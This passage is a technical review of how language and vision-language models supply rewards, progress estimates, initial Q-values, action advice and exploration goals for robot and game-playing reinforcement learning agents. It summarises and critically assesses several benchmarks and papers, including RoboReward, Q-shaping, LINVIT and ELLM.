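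### How accurate are the models?

The benchmark has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of real robot, and none of its task descriptions appear in the training data. A person checked every example and discarded those with an unjustified score. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including two of their own. The table gives the average error for some of these models, along with the lowest and highest error on any of the benchmark's 23 datasets.

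| Model | Rank | Overall error | RoboArena | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 1.59 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 1.37 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.28 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.07 |

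No model did well on everything. RoboReward 8B was off by only 0.10 on a set of simple pick-and-place tasks but by 1.39 on a set where two arms unfold a towel. Average rank is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for a particular robot, and it would be better to test a few models on episodes from that robot.

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability. It helped write the artificial failures, and only those whose scores it agreed with were kept, so the benchmark contains fewer examples that it would get wrong. The people who made the final check also saw its explanation for each score. On RoboArena, where the scores came from people, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B. RoboReward 8B did best there too. The general-purpose models tested all date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

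Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better robot. In simulation, they trained robots on three tasks using versions of one reward model saved at different stages of its training. The correlation between a version's accuracy and the robots' eventual success was 0.83. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose a reward model without fully training a robot with each candidate. But the result comes from versions of a single model, and average error treats scoring a failure too high the same as scoring a success too low, though these mistakes may affect an agent differently.

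### From the benchmark to a real robot

The next test used a real robot arm and two tasks that neither the robot nor the reward models had trained on. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning, with a reward only at the end of each episode. The reward came from a person, RoboReward 8B, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots. The table shows success over 20 trials.

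| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's lead over Gemini is large on both tasks. The difference between RoboReward and the human reward is less certain, since on the drawer task it is only two trials out of 20. The two models rank in the same order on the benchmark, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence that the benchmark predicts results on real robots.

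Gemini's mistakes on the drawer task included a false positive and a false negative. In the false positive, the arm missed the handle and ended up to the right of it with the drawer still closed, but the model gave a 5. In the false negative, the arm pulled the drawer open, but the model gave a 2. When the researchers asked for a detailed description of the failed attempt, the model correctly listed the objects on the table, including the label on a can of green beans. It then described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, neither of which the video clearly shows. Its description of the successful attempt stopped with the gripper in front of the handle, before the drawer opened.

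So the model recognised the scene but not the few moments that decide the outcome. Lee and colleagues think it filled in those moments with a typical story about a robot and a drawer. If so, near misses will be especially hard to judge because they look most like the typical story. A robot produces many near misses while it is learning.

### Accepting only confident answers

In some systems a false positive does more damage than a false negative, and a simple change to how the system reads the model's answer can reduce one while increasing the other. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot partly on imagined episodes. A video-generating model predicts what the cameras would show as the robot acts, a vision-language model selects the episodes it judges successful, and the robot learns to imitate those. If the vision-language model accepts a failed episode, the robot learns to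 copy the failure, whereas rejecting a successful one only wastes some computing time because the system can generate more.

The researchers labelled 40 episodes by hand to test the filter. When the model answered only yes or no, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so more than a third of the episodes it accepted were failures.

A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a direct answer of "yes" may have had a probability of just 0.55. VLAW accepts an episode only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8. Guo and colleagues report that this substantially reduced false positives. A stricter threshold can also reject more true successes, but this matters less for VLAW than for a robot learning only from real episodes, because VLAW generates 500 imagined episodes per task in each round, compared with 50 real ones.

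Average success on five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard, rose from 46% to 87% after two rounds. With training on successful real episodes alone, it reached 75%. The researchers didn't train a robot without the threshold, so its share of the improvement is unknown. A threshold also can't remove mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

### Combining several estimates of progress

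A score at the end of an episode doesn't show the robot which of its actions helped. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people to judge progress throughout an episode. The model uses views from several cameras, including one on the robot's wrist, because the arm often hides the object from a single camera.

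People first divided the task in each training video into steps by marking the key moments. Every step then counts for the same share of progress, however long it takes. With the t/T rule, a robot that paused for ten seconds would appear to make progress during the pause.

The model compares two moments and predicts a "hop". When the robot makes progress, the hop is the share of the remaining distance that it has covered. When it slips back, the hop is negative, and its size is the share of earlier progress that the robot has lost. On a scale from 0 (start) to 1 (finished), going from 0.5 to 0.75 is a hop of 0.5, and going from 0.5 to 0.25 is a hop of −0.5. Because hops are relative, the progress estimate stays between 0 and 1 even when predictions are wrong. If a robot is at 0.8, adding three mistaken gains of 0.1 gives an impossible total of 1.1, while three mistaken hops of 0.5 give 0.9,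 0.95 and 0.975.

Small errors can still accumulate over a long episode, so the system makes three estimates of current progress. One adds the latest hop to the previous estimate, another compares the current images with those from the start, and the third compares them with an image of the goal. The standard version averages the three.

An optional check deals with situations that the training videos didn't cover, where the model may give high scores for no good reason. Tan and colleagues observed that the estimate from the start, F, and the estimate from the goal, B, tend to disagree in such situations. The system therefore multiplies each update by a weight:

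w = exp(−α d²), where d = |B − F| / average of B and F

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the average to avoid dividing by zero. With α at 1, estimates of 0.45 and 0.55 give a weight of 0.96, so the update goes through almost unchanged. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.9 give a weight of 0.08, so the system mostly keeps its previous value. The weighting can catch errors only when the two estimates differ, so if the model mistakes a hovering object for a placed one from both directions, the weight stays high.

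The system converts the progress estimates into an extra reward for the robot that, like potential-based shaping, is meant to leave the best policy unchanged.

For a new task, the model first adapts to a single human demonstration. Tan and colleagues report that the robots' success rate then rose from almost zero to 95% within about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. The model's estimates had a value-order correlation of 0.953, far above GVL's results, but GVL had no training on robots. Lee and colleagues couldn't include Robo-Dopamine in their benchmark because its trained models weren't yet public, so the two approaches haven't been compared directly on the same failed episodes.

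## What does a language model add by initialising the value function?

A designer can initialise an agent's Q-values with estimates of progress, such as those from Generative Value Learning. The agent then learns from the task's own reward, which is unchanged.

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for an agent that keeps its Q-values in a table, initialising those values has the same effect as potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in potential between successive states.

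### Why the two methods are equivalent

Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward on every step in addition to the task's reward. The other receives only the task's reward, but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to its Q-values in each state s.

In the key-and-door grid, the potentials were 0 at the start, 0.3 with the key in hand, 0.6 with the door open and 0 at the goal. If the shaped learner's action values all start at 0, the initialised learner's start at 0.3 for every action in the state with the key and 0.6 for every action in the state with the open door. The table shows the error in each learner's update, with γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5.

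| Step | Shaped learner | Initialised learner |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0.27 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.27 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 |
| Open the door | 0.24 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.24 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Reach the goal | 0.40 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.40 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Take the key again, next episode | 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.12 − 0.135 = 0.243 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.42 − 0.135 = 0.243 |

The shaped and initialised learners have the same errors but different Q-values. After the first success, opening the door has a Q-value of 0.12 for the shaped learner and 0.42 for the initialised one. The difference is always 0.3, the potential of the state with the key.

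To prove this in general, write each Q-value as its starting value plus Δ, the sum of all changes so far. Let Q₀ be the shaped learner's starting value, and suppose the two learners' changes have matched up to now. Their next errors are:

shaped: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

initialised: r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

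Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can move outside the maximum, which turns the second line into the first. All the changes are 0 before training, and equal updates keep them matching.

The proof assumes that both learners have the same experience. They will if they choose actions using only the differences between Q-values in a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of them doesn't change the differences. Most common rules do this, including always taking the action with the highest Q-value, taking that action but sometimes a random one, and softmax, which picks actions with higher Q-values more often. The proof also assumes that Q-values are stored in a table, so that each update changes a single entry, and that the potential stays fixed. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for equivalence as unrealistically strict.

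A potential is one number per state, so it can't indicate that one action is better than another before the agent has tried them. Setting each Q-value separately can give the agent more information, for instance that toggling is the right action in front of a locked door, but it can also introduce more mistakes.

### What changes with a neural network

In a table, the open door keeps the designer's initial value until the agent gets there. In a neural network, values depend on the same weights, so learning about one state also changes the estimates for others. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that untrained deep Q-networks (DQNs, which do Q-learning with a network instead of a table) usually gave values between −1 and 1 on two simple control tasks. They warn that the values of unvisited states can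 drift during training. A language model's estimate for the open door could therefore disappear before the agent opens the door.

A shaping reward doesn't fade in this way, because the agent receives it again on every visit. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might keep an advantage in continuous state spaces, because the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's network can't represent well.

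Shaping also lets the designer change the potential during training without changing the best policy. No single set of starting values has the same effect as a changing potential. Müller and Kudenko's 2026 system takes its potential from a vision-language model and keeps improving that potential throughout training.

### Starting too high or too low

Starting values also determine how an agent explores. Suppose every Q-value starts at the same number, Q₀. When the agent first tries an action, the update moves that action's value towards r + γQ₀, where r includes any shaping reward. The value rises if

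r > (1 − γ) Q₀

With Q₀ = −1 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is −0.1, so even a step with a reward of 0 raises the action's value. At a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises from −1 to −0.95. The action now looks better than any action the agent hasn't tried, so the agent repeats it. With Q₀ = 1, the same step lowers the value to 0.95, and the agent tries something else. This is why initial values below the true ones can make the search for a goal so slow, as Wiewiora warned.

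A model can rank states correctly and still cause this problem. The true values in the grid are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each keeps the order and gives −0.19, −0.1 and 0. But when an agent waits at the start, its estimate of the value of waiting now rises from −0.19 towards 0.9 × −0.19 = −0.171, so waiting looks like an improvement. With the true values, the estimate falls from 0.81 towards 0.729.

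High starting values also slow learning, because the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it settles on the good ones. In a 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko tested different starting values on a 25×25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential, so that every correct step gave a shaped reward of 0. Even with this guidance, agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to settle, because untried actions looked as good as correct ones. Setting the starting values just 0.01 below the true values of the correct actions solved this.

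Their remedy is to add a constant, b / (γ − 1), to the potential of every state where the episode continues, with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the task's usual reward per step. For Q₀ = −1, γ = 0.9 and r = 0, b is −0.1 and the constant is 1. By Wiewiora's theorem, this is the same as raising the starting values from −1 to 0.

The correction worked well when the only reward was at the goal. With starting values of −1, 0 and 1, agents learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when they used the matching constant. The correction was less reliable when the task gave a reward of −1 on every step. The potential must be 0 where an episode ends, but the correction made all the other potentials strongly negative, so ending an episode anywhere earned a large bonus. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

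Müller and Kudenko also tested the shift on deep networks, but these tests provide little evidence about starting values. With γ at 0.99, starting values between −1 and 1 change b by at most 0.01, while the reward per step changes it by 1, so they corrected only for the reward.

### Asking a model for Q-values

Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, had GPT-4 supply Q-values directly. In this method, called LLM-guided Q-learning, GPT-4 reads a description of the task and writes a short program that returns a list of examples. Each example consists of a state, an action and a Q-value, which is high for a helpful action and zero or negative for an unhelpful one. Before training, the system adjusts the agent's value network to reduce the average of

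(Qᵢ − q(sᵢ, aᵢ))²

where Qᵢ is GPT-4's value for example i and q is the network's. The agent then trains on the task's own reward with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, in which one network picks actions and two others estimate their values.

The main test covered eight control tasks. The table shows how many thousand steps each method needed to reach 80% of the best performance, based on the average of ten runs.

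| Task | Examples from GPT-4 | TD3 | TD3 with GPT-4's values | Fastest of three other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | 4 | failed | 140 | failed |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 3 | 30 | 25 | 28 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Hopper | 2 | 474 | 269 | 634 |
| Two-legged walker | 2 | 569 | 514 | 524 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 844 | 689 | 716 |
| Four-legged ant | 2 | 444 | 389 | over 1,000 |
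| Humanoid | 2 | 664 | 594 | 444 |

GPT-4's values helped TD3 on every task. The saving was 43% on the hopper and 10% to 20% on the other six tasks that TD3 could learn by itself. The car benefited most, which makes sense because it has to rock back and forth to build up speed before it can reach the goal.

It is surprising that so few examples made a difference. GPT-4 gave values for just two state-action pairs, although the humanoid's state consists of 376 numbers and its action of 17. All other values depended on how the network generalised. GPT-4 received human feedback as well as task descriptions, so some of the knowledge may have come from a person.

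Wu also deliberately gave the pendulum agent wrong values, in effect rewarding it for letting the pendulum hang still. The agent recovered whether the wrong values came at the start, during training, after it had learned the task, or every 10,000 steps. An agent given a misleading shaping reward that wasn't based on a potential didn't recover. The agent's recovery from wrong values supports the idea that experience can correct them, but the pendulum task is an easy case because it gives an informative reward on every step and TD3 learns it in 5,000 steps.

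### What the convergence theorems cover

Wu supports the method with two theorems. The first concerns the Bellman update, which recalculates every Q-value from the rewards and next states in the agent's data. Applying this update to two different tables of Q-values multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. With γ at 0.9, a gap of 1 is at most 0.35 after ten updates and about 0.005 after fifty. The table therefore converges to the same fixed point it would have reached without the model's values, whatever those were.

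But this fixed point depends on the data the agent has collected. If an agent in the key-and-door grid fails in all of its first thousand episodes, the data contain no reward, and the fixed point is 0 everywhere. The theorem then guarantees only that the agent will lose the language model's initial values and learn nothing in their place. Wu acknowledges that the learned policy remains worse than the best one if the data never include the best route.

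A starting value that is too low can cause this by keeping the agent away from the action it needs. Wu recommends low values for moves that clearly don't help, such as moving a robot arm backwards when it should operate a drawer in front of it. A low value for moving back is sensible while the arm is approaching the drawer. But once the gripper holds the handle, the arm has to move backwards to open the drawer, and a network that has learned a low value for that move may apply it there too.

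The second theorem gives a number of samples sufficient to get close to the fixed point. This number grows with the square of the number of states, so it doesn't directly apply to a robot with continuous joint angles. It is also the same whether the model's values are good or bad. Neither theorem shows that a model's values speed up learning, so the case for using them depends on experiments.

### The reported gain from Q-shaping

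*From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) extended the method and tested it on 20 tasks with robots and drones. GPT-4o supplies good and bad examples as before. After fitting the value network, the system also adjusts the network that picks actions to favour the good actions over the bad ones. Wu reports an average improvement of 16.87% over the best baseline on each task, and 55.39% over TD3 alone.

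The procedure starts 20 agents for each task. They explore for 5,000 steps, receive GPT-4o's values and explore for another 10,000 steps. The system then drops the 10 weaker agents and reports the average of the rest, while the baseline results are averages of ten ordinary runs. If 20 equally good agents differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better half will average about 8 points more than the whole group. How much of this advantage remains at the end depends on how long the effects of early luck last.

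An ablation on four robot-arm tasks gives a rough idea of what this initialisation adds. The table shows how many steps, in thousands, it took to reach 80% of the best performance.

| Version | Close a door | Open a drawer | Sweep an object into a hole | Close a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | failed | failed | failed | 760 |
| With GPT-4o's guidance | 30 | 275 | 860 | 365 |
| With guidance and selection | 25 | 265 | 790 | 215 |

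The guidance had a large effect on these tasks. Selection saved between 4% and 41% of the remaining steps, with an average of 17%. This average is about as large as the headline gain over the best baseline, though the two averages cover different sets of tasks. However, one agent is dropped for every agent kept, and each dropped agent has already used 15,000 steps. On the door task, that is more than the 5,000 steps that selection saved.

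The ablation switches the two kinds of guidance on and off together, so the benefit could come mainly from guiding the action network, with the starting Q-values adding little.

Wu also reports that, on average over the same four tasks, Q-shaping's peak performance was 253.8% higher than that of the better of Text2Reward and Eureka. But Eureka had only one round of 16 candidates in this comparison, so it couldn't revise its rewards.

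### Measuring values by following the model's advice

Asking a model what to do may be easier than asking it what each state is worth. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) asks for the actions and then measures the values. The researchers give Claude Sonnet 5.5 a description of a MiniGrid task and the documentation for RLang, a small language for passing task knowledge to agents. Claude writes an advice policy made of rules, such as picking up the key if it is directly ahead. The researchers watch how the policy behaves and describe any faults for Claude to correct. The simplest task needed no corrections, and the hardest needed about six.

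The first method, a direct warm start, runs the advice policy, keeps the successful episodes and trains a DQN on them before the agent starts to practise. On three tasks involving keys, doors and boxes, the agent learned much faster early on than an ordinary DQN, whose return stayed near zero for most of training. But the network learns only about the actions in the advice, so it tends to copy them, including the wrong ones.

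The second method, value warm start, avoids copying the actions. The system runs the advice policy for 200 episodes and uses all of them, including failures, to train a second network, the clone, to imitate the advice. In this experiment the advice policy can read the whole state of the grid, but the clone, like the agent, sees only a small area in front of it. The system then runs the clone for another 200 episodes, records the return that followed each step, and trains a network V to predict these returns from what the clone saw. Finally, it copies V into the agent's Q-network so that every action in a state starts with the same value, the value V predicts for that state.

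Suppose V is 0.2 at the start of the key-and-door grid and 0.4 once the agent has the key, and γ is 0.9. All the actions at the start begin with a value of 0.2, so the agent has no preference. If it takes the key, the error is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16, which raises the value of that action. Turning on the spot leaves V at 0.2, so the error is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 and the value of turning falls. The agent needs to try each action only once to distinguish them.

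If the Q-values were stored in a table, initialising them with V would be the same as starting them at 0 and using V as a shaping potential. Failed clone episodes also lower V for the states they visit, so V reflects what the advice achieves rather than a language model's guess about it.

### Advice with missing skills

To test how much bad advice matters, Kadkol and Wong used UnlockPickup, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and fetch a box from the next room. They started with an optimal advice policy from Claude, divided into eight sub-skills. They replaced one or two of five sub-skills with random actions, trying every combination, and trained five agents for each version. The table shows results for four of the five single replacements.

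| Random sub-skill | Return from following the advice | Agent with value warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Opening the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Going to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | about 0.2 | similar, but only near the end of training |

An ordinary DQN stayed near zero throughout. When the actions for going to the door or finding the box were random, the trained agents performed much better than the advice they had started from. Random actions next to the key or the door did little harm, because an agent there soon picks the right action by chance.

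With two sub-skills missing, most versions still reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest version, in which going to the door and finding the box were both random, levelled off at a return of around 0.6, with large differences between runs.

The direct warm start did worse with the same faulty advice. Its agents copied the advice, so their returns usually started high, but then fell to almost zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. Kadkol and Wong think new updates overwrote the copied behaviour before the agent had learned to make up for the missing skill. After 2 million steps, the returns of agents with one sub-skill missing had recovered to only 0.4–0.7. Agents with value warm start had no initial preference among actions, so their returns began near zero, but didn't collapse later.

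These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the starting values, because in both methods the agent also follows the advice while it explores. At the start of training, half of its actions are exploratory and half of those come from the advice policy, so 25% of all actions are advised. That share falls to 2.5% over the first fifth of training. On a task with a rare reward, following good advice a quarter of the time could account for most of the benefit. The ordinary DQN had neither the advice nor the starting values. Separating the two effects would require testing an agent that explores with the advice but starts from random values.

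Random actions are also a milder fault than the consistent mistakes a language model is more likely to make, such as trying the door before fetching the key. An agent that copies a consistent mistake may never get past it. Kadkol and Wong tested something closer to this with the direct warm start, using three handwritten policies that imitated the range of quality they had seen from language models. On UnlockPickup, agents that started from the worst policy, which couldn't put the subgoals in order, levelled off at a return of about 0.1. Agents that started from the better two began at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. Kadkol and Wong didn't repeat this test with value warm start.

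### How much comes from the language model?

A clean test of initial values would train the same agent twice with the same exploration, starting once from a language model's values and once from the usual initialisation. Wu's first comparison with TD3 comes close, though it also involves a cap on the values the network learns from. Most of the direct evidence for values supplied by a large language model comes from the eight tasks in that comparison.

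Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar comparison with tables of Q-values. They fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to read a maze written as rows of digits and predict the optimal Q-value of every move. Agents that started from these predictions got close to the optimal values much sooner than agents that started from zero. But BERT had first been trained on 30,000 examples for each maze size, labelled with the optimal values. Preparing the data and training took about 20 hours per size. BERT's knowledge of mazes came from those solutions, so the result shows that good starting values help, but it doesn't show that a language model can supply them without such training.

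Their analysis also shows how much a better start can save. The largest error in the table after k blocks of training is, with high probability, at most

(1 − ρ)ᵏ E₀ / (1 − γ) + a remainder

where E₀ is the largest error at the start and ρ is the rate at which errors shrink. Only the first term depends on the starting values. If ρ is 0.1, halving E₀ saves log 2 / log(1/0.9), or about 7 blocks, and reducing it tenfold saves about 22, no matter how accurate the final values need to be. This is a fairly small benefit. But the bound assumes that the agent visits every state and action often enough, so it leaves out the main reason to want good starting values on a task like DoorKey, which is that they can lead the agent to the goal in the first place.

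A language model can also provide the initial values indirectly, by playing the first few episodes. In *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025) had Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, play ten episodes of each of six small tasks, such as balancing a pole and crossing a frozen lake. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on these episodes for 1,000 steps and then continued by itself. On four of the tasks, it learned the best policy with a tenth to a half of the data it would otherwise have needed.

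As a control, which the other studies lack, Duong and colleagues repeated the pre-training with ten episodes of random play, and with episodes from an agent learning from scratch. Both worked much worse than Qwen's episodes, so the benefit didn't come just from having extra training. Qwen's play was often far from optimal, but it visited useful states. A 32-billion-parameter model gave no clear advantage over the 7-billion one, and a 0.5-billion one was no use. The tasks are standard teaching examples, though, which probably appear many times in a language model's training text.

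### Starting from a model of how things move

Another option is to give the network a rough idea of how its surroundings behave, without supplying any values. *ProDVI* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.5 to write a program that predicts the next observation from the current one and the robot's action. GPT-5.5 receives a description of what each number in the observation means and, if available, facts such as the masses of the robot's parts. The first part of the agent's value network, which turns a state and action into an internal summary, is then trained to reproduce the program's predictions for many random observations and actions.

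The agent starts with a mixture of the trained weights and new random ones, because networks that have trained for a long time can become worse at learning new things. After initialisation, the agent uses neither GPT-5.5 nor its program. The program contains nothing about the task, so one program covered standing, walking, trotting and running for a simulated dog.

The table shows average scores on five tasks from OpenAI Gym and seven harder ones from the DeepMind Control Suite. The two algorithms are the same, except that the second already learns to predict the next observation during training.

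| Tasks and training steps | First algorithm | With ProDVI | Second algorithm | With ProDVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, 250,000 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| Gym, 1 million | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| Control Suite, 250,000 | 359 | 396 | 394 | 433 |
| Control Suite, 500,000 | 589 | 620 | 628 | 646 |

ProDVI improved every average, most clearly early in training on the Gym tasks. By the end, the uncertainty ranges overlap in three of the four comparisons. We would expect this if the initial values help at first and experience gradually replaces them. GPT-5.5 never has to rate how good a state is, so it can't directly give the agent a wrong preference. But it also can't provide the goal's location, so it would probably help less with a task like DoorKey, where the hard part is finding a rare reward.

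### Penalising departures from the model's advice

LINVIT, from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, takes advice about actions from a language model but leaves the starting values alone. The model gives a probability to each possible action, and the agent pays a penalty for choosing differently. The value of a state becomes

V(s) = max over π of [ Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − λ KL(π ‖ π_LLM) ]

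where π is the agent's policy in that state, π_LLM is the language model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is 0 when they are the same.

Suppose the agent stands in front of the locked door with the key, and the model gives toggling a probability of 0.8 and dropping the key 0.02. For a policy that always takes one action, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that action, so it is 0.22 for toggling and 3.9 for dropping the key. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.39. The agent would prefer always dropping the key only if its value, before the penalty, were at least about 0.37 higher than that of always toggling.

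A wrong starting value fades as the agent learns, but this penalty applies throughout training. If the model gives the right action a probability of 0, the penalty for always taking it is infinite, so the agent can't learn it. Otherwise, Zhang and colleagues prove that the agent can get within any chosen distance ε of the best return. The proof sets λ to ε divided by twice the divergence between the best policy and the model's, which limits the best policy's total penalty to ε/2. Nobody knows this divergence in advance.

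They also conclude that the agent needs less data the closer the model's policy is to the best one. The number of episodes in their theorem doesn't show this. It is

T = C H⁶ S A⁴ log²(HSA/δ) / ε²

where C is a constant, H the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the allowed chance of failure. The divergence doesn't appear, so T is the same for a good model and a poor one.

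The experiments use a simplified version called SLINVIT, which searches for a plan instead of training an agent. The language model proposes several actions at each step, and the system follows the sequence with the best combination of estimated value and probability under the model. On 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, the estimated value is the share of the task's conditions already met, calculated by code that the language model wrote and a person checked. SLINVIT succeeded on 97% of these tasks. The next best method, Reflexion, in which a language model reviews its failures and tries again, succeeded on 92.5%. On database queries, SLINVIT succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the best alternative. SLINVIT needs the language model whenever it acts, so these results are evidence for combining the model's suggestions with a separate estimate of value, but they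 don't test whether LINVIT's penalty makes an agent learn faster.

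## Can a language model propose useful auxiliary tasks?

An auxiliary task can be either an extra goal with its own reward or an extra prediction that the agent's network learns to make. Pursuing an extra goal usually takes practice time away from the main task, but making a prediction doesn't.

Auxiliary tasks helped agents before language models were used to propose them. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) gave a robot arm simple extra goals, such as moving an object, and a scheduler that switched between goals during an episode. After moving a block, the arm is still close to it, so it is more likely to discover how to lift it. But people had to choose these goals.

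### Asking for goals during play

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used a language model to choose an agent's goals. In the first phase of their method, ELLM, the agent gets no reward from the game. A program describes in words what the agent sees, carries and lacks. The language model receives this description, a list of verbs the agent can use, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" If a tree and a cow are nearby, the model might suggest chopping the tree and attacking the cow.

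After the agent acts, a second program describes what it did, such as "chop tree". A small language model turns this description and each suggested goal into embeddings, and ELLM measures the cosine similarity between the description and each goal. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, the agent receives it as a reward. Otherwise, the reward is 0. For example, with a threshold of 0.8 and similarities of 0.95 and 0.4 to two goals, the agent would receive 0.95.

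ELLM also drops any goal the agent has already achieved in the current episode. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, the agent kept repeating a few easy goals. Motif divides its reward by message counts to discourage the same kind of repetition.

The first test was in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. Crafter normally has a "do" action, whose effect depends on the object in front of the agent. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a furnace. This change makes common sense more useful than in the original game.

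Agents trained with ELLM unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents trained to seek novelty unlocked fewer than three, even when rewarded for each new verb-object combination, sensible or not. Agents with a hand-coded reward for every sensible goal currently possible unlocked about nine. The language model's choice of goals made a large difference, but the model left out some important goals or got them wrong.

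| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and possible | Chop a tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | Mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in this game | Build a house | 5.0% | 0% |

Impossible goals did little harm because the agent never received a reward for them. Goals like mining grass did more harm because the software counted a goal as achieved if the agent tried the action in front of the object named in the goal. As a result, about a third of the rewards went to pointless behaviour.

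Missing goals can do the most harm. The language model's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone. ELLM doesn't reward goals missing from those suggestions, so one missing goal can keep the agent from achieving anything that depends on it.

People also supplied some of the useful knowledge, since six of the ten sensible actions for which agents received rewards already appeared in the prompt's worked examples. In a preliminary test with only two example actions and longer instructions, the share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%, but the agents did about as well. A list of mostly bad goals can evidently still help exploration if it includes enough good ones.

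### Replacing the perfect descriptions

The programs that wrote the descriptions had access to the simulator's internal state, which a real robot wouldn't have. Du and colleagues therefore trained a network to describe the agent's actions from images, using 847 human-written captions and 900 synthetic ones. With the network's captions, the agent missed the reward for 11% of achievements on average. It never received a reward for chopping grass, because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, instead of the action.

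False positives were more common, especially between goals that shared words. For example, an agent that chopped a tree was also likely to get the reward for chopping grass. Performance dropped more for ELLM than for the other methods, but ELLM still did fairly well in the three runs. The network replaced only the description of what the agent did, so the language model still received perfect descriptions of the scene.

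### Using the skills on a real task

In the second phase, the agent has to learn a specific task. Continuing to train the same network worked badly in Crafter, whichever method had trained it in the first phase. Rewards were now much rarer, so familiar actions brought less reward than the network predicted. Agents often unlearned their skills, including how to move around.

Du and colleagues got better results by training a new agent and letting the agent from the first phase choose half of the new agent's exploratory actions. They tried this on seven tasks, such as placing a crafting table, attacking a cow and planting two plants in a row. Only ELLM had some success on all seven. The version of ELLM that receives goals as input did best on average, but the researchers also gave it the list of subgoals for each task. Results varied a lot between runs, depending on which skills an agent happened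 to learn in the first phase.

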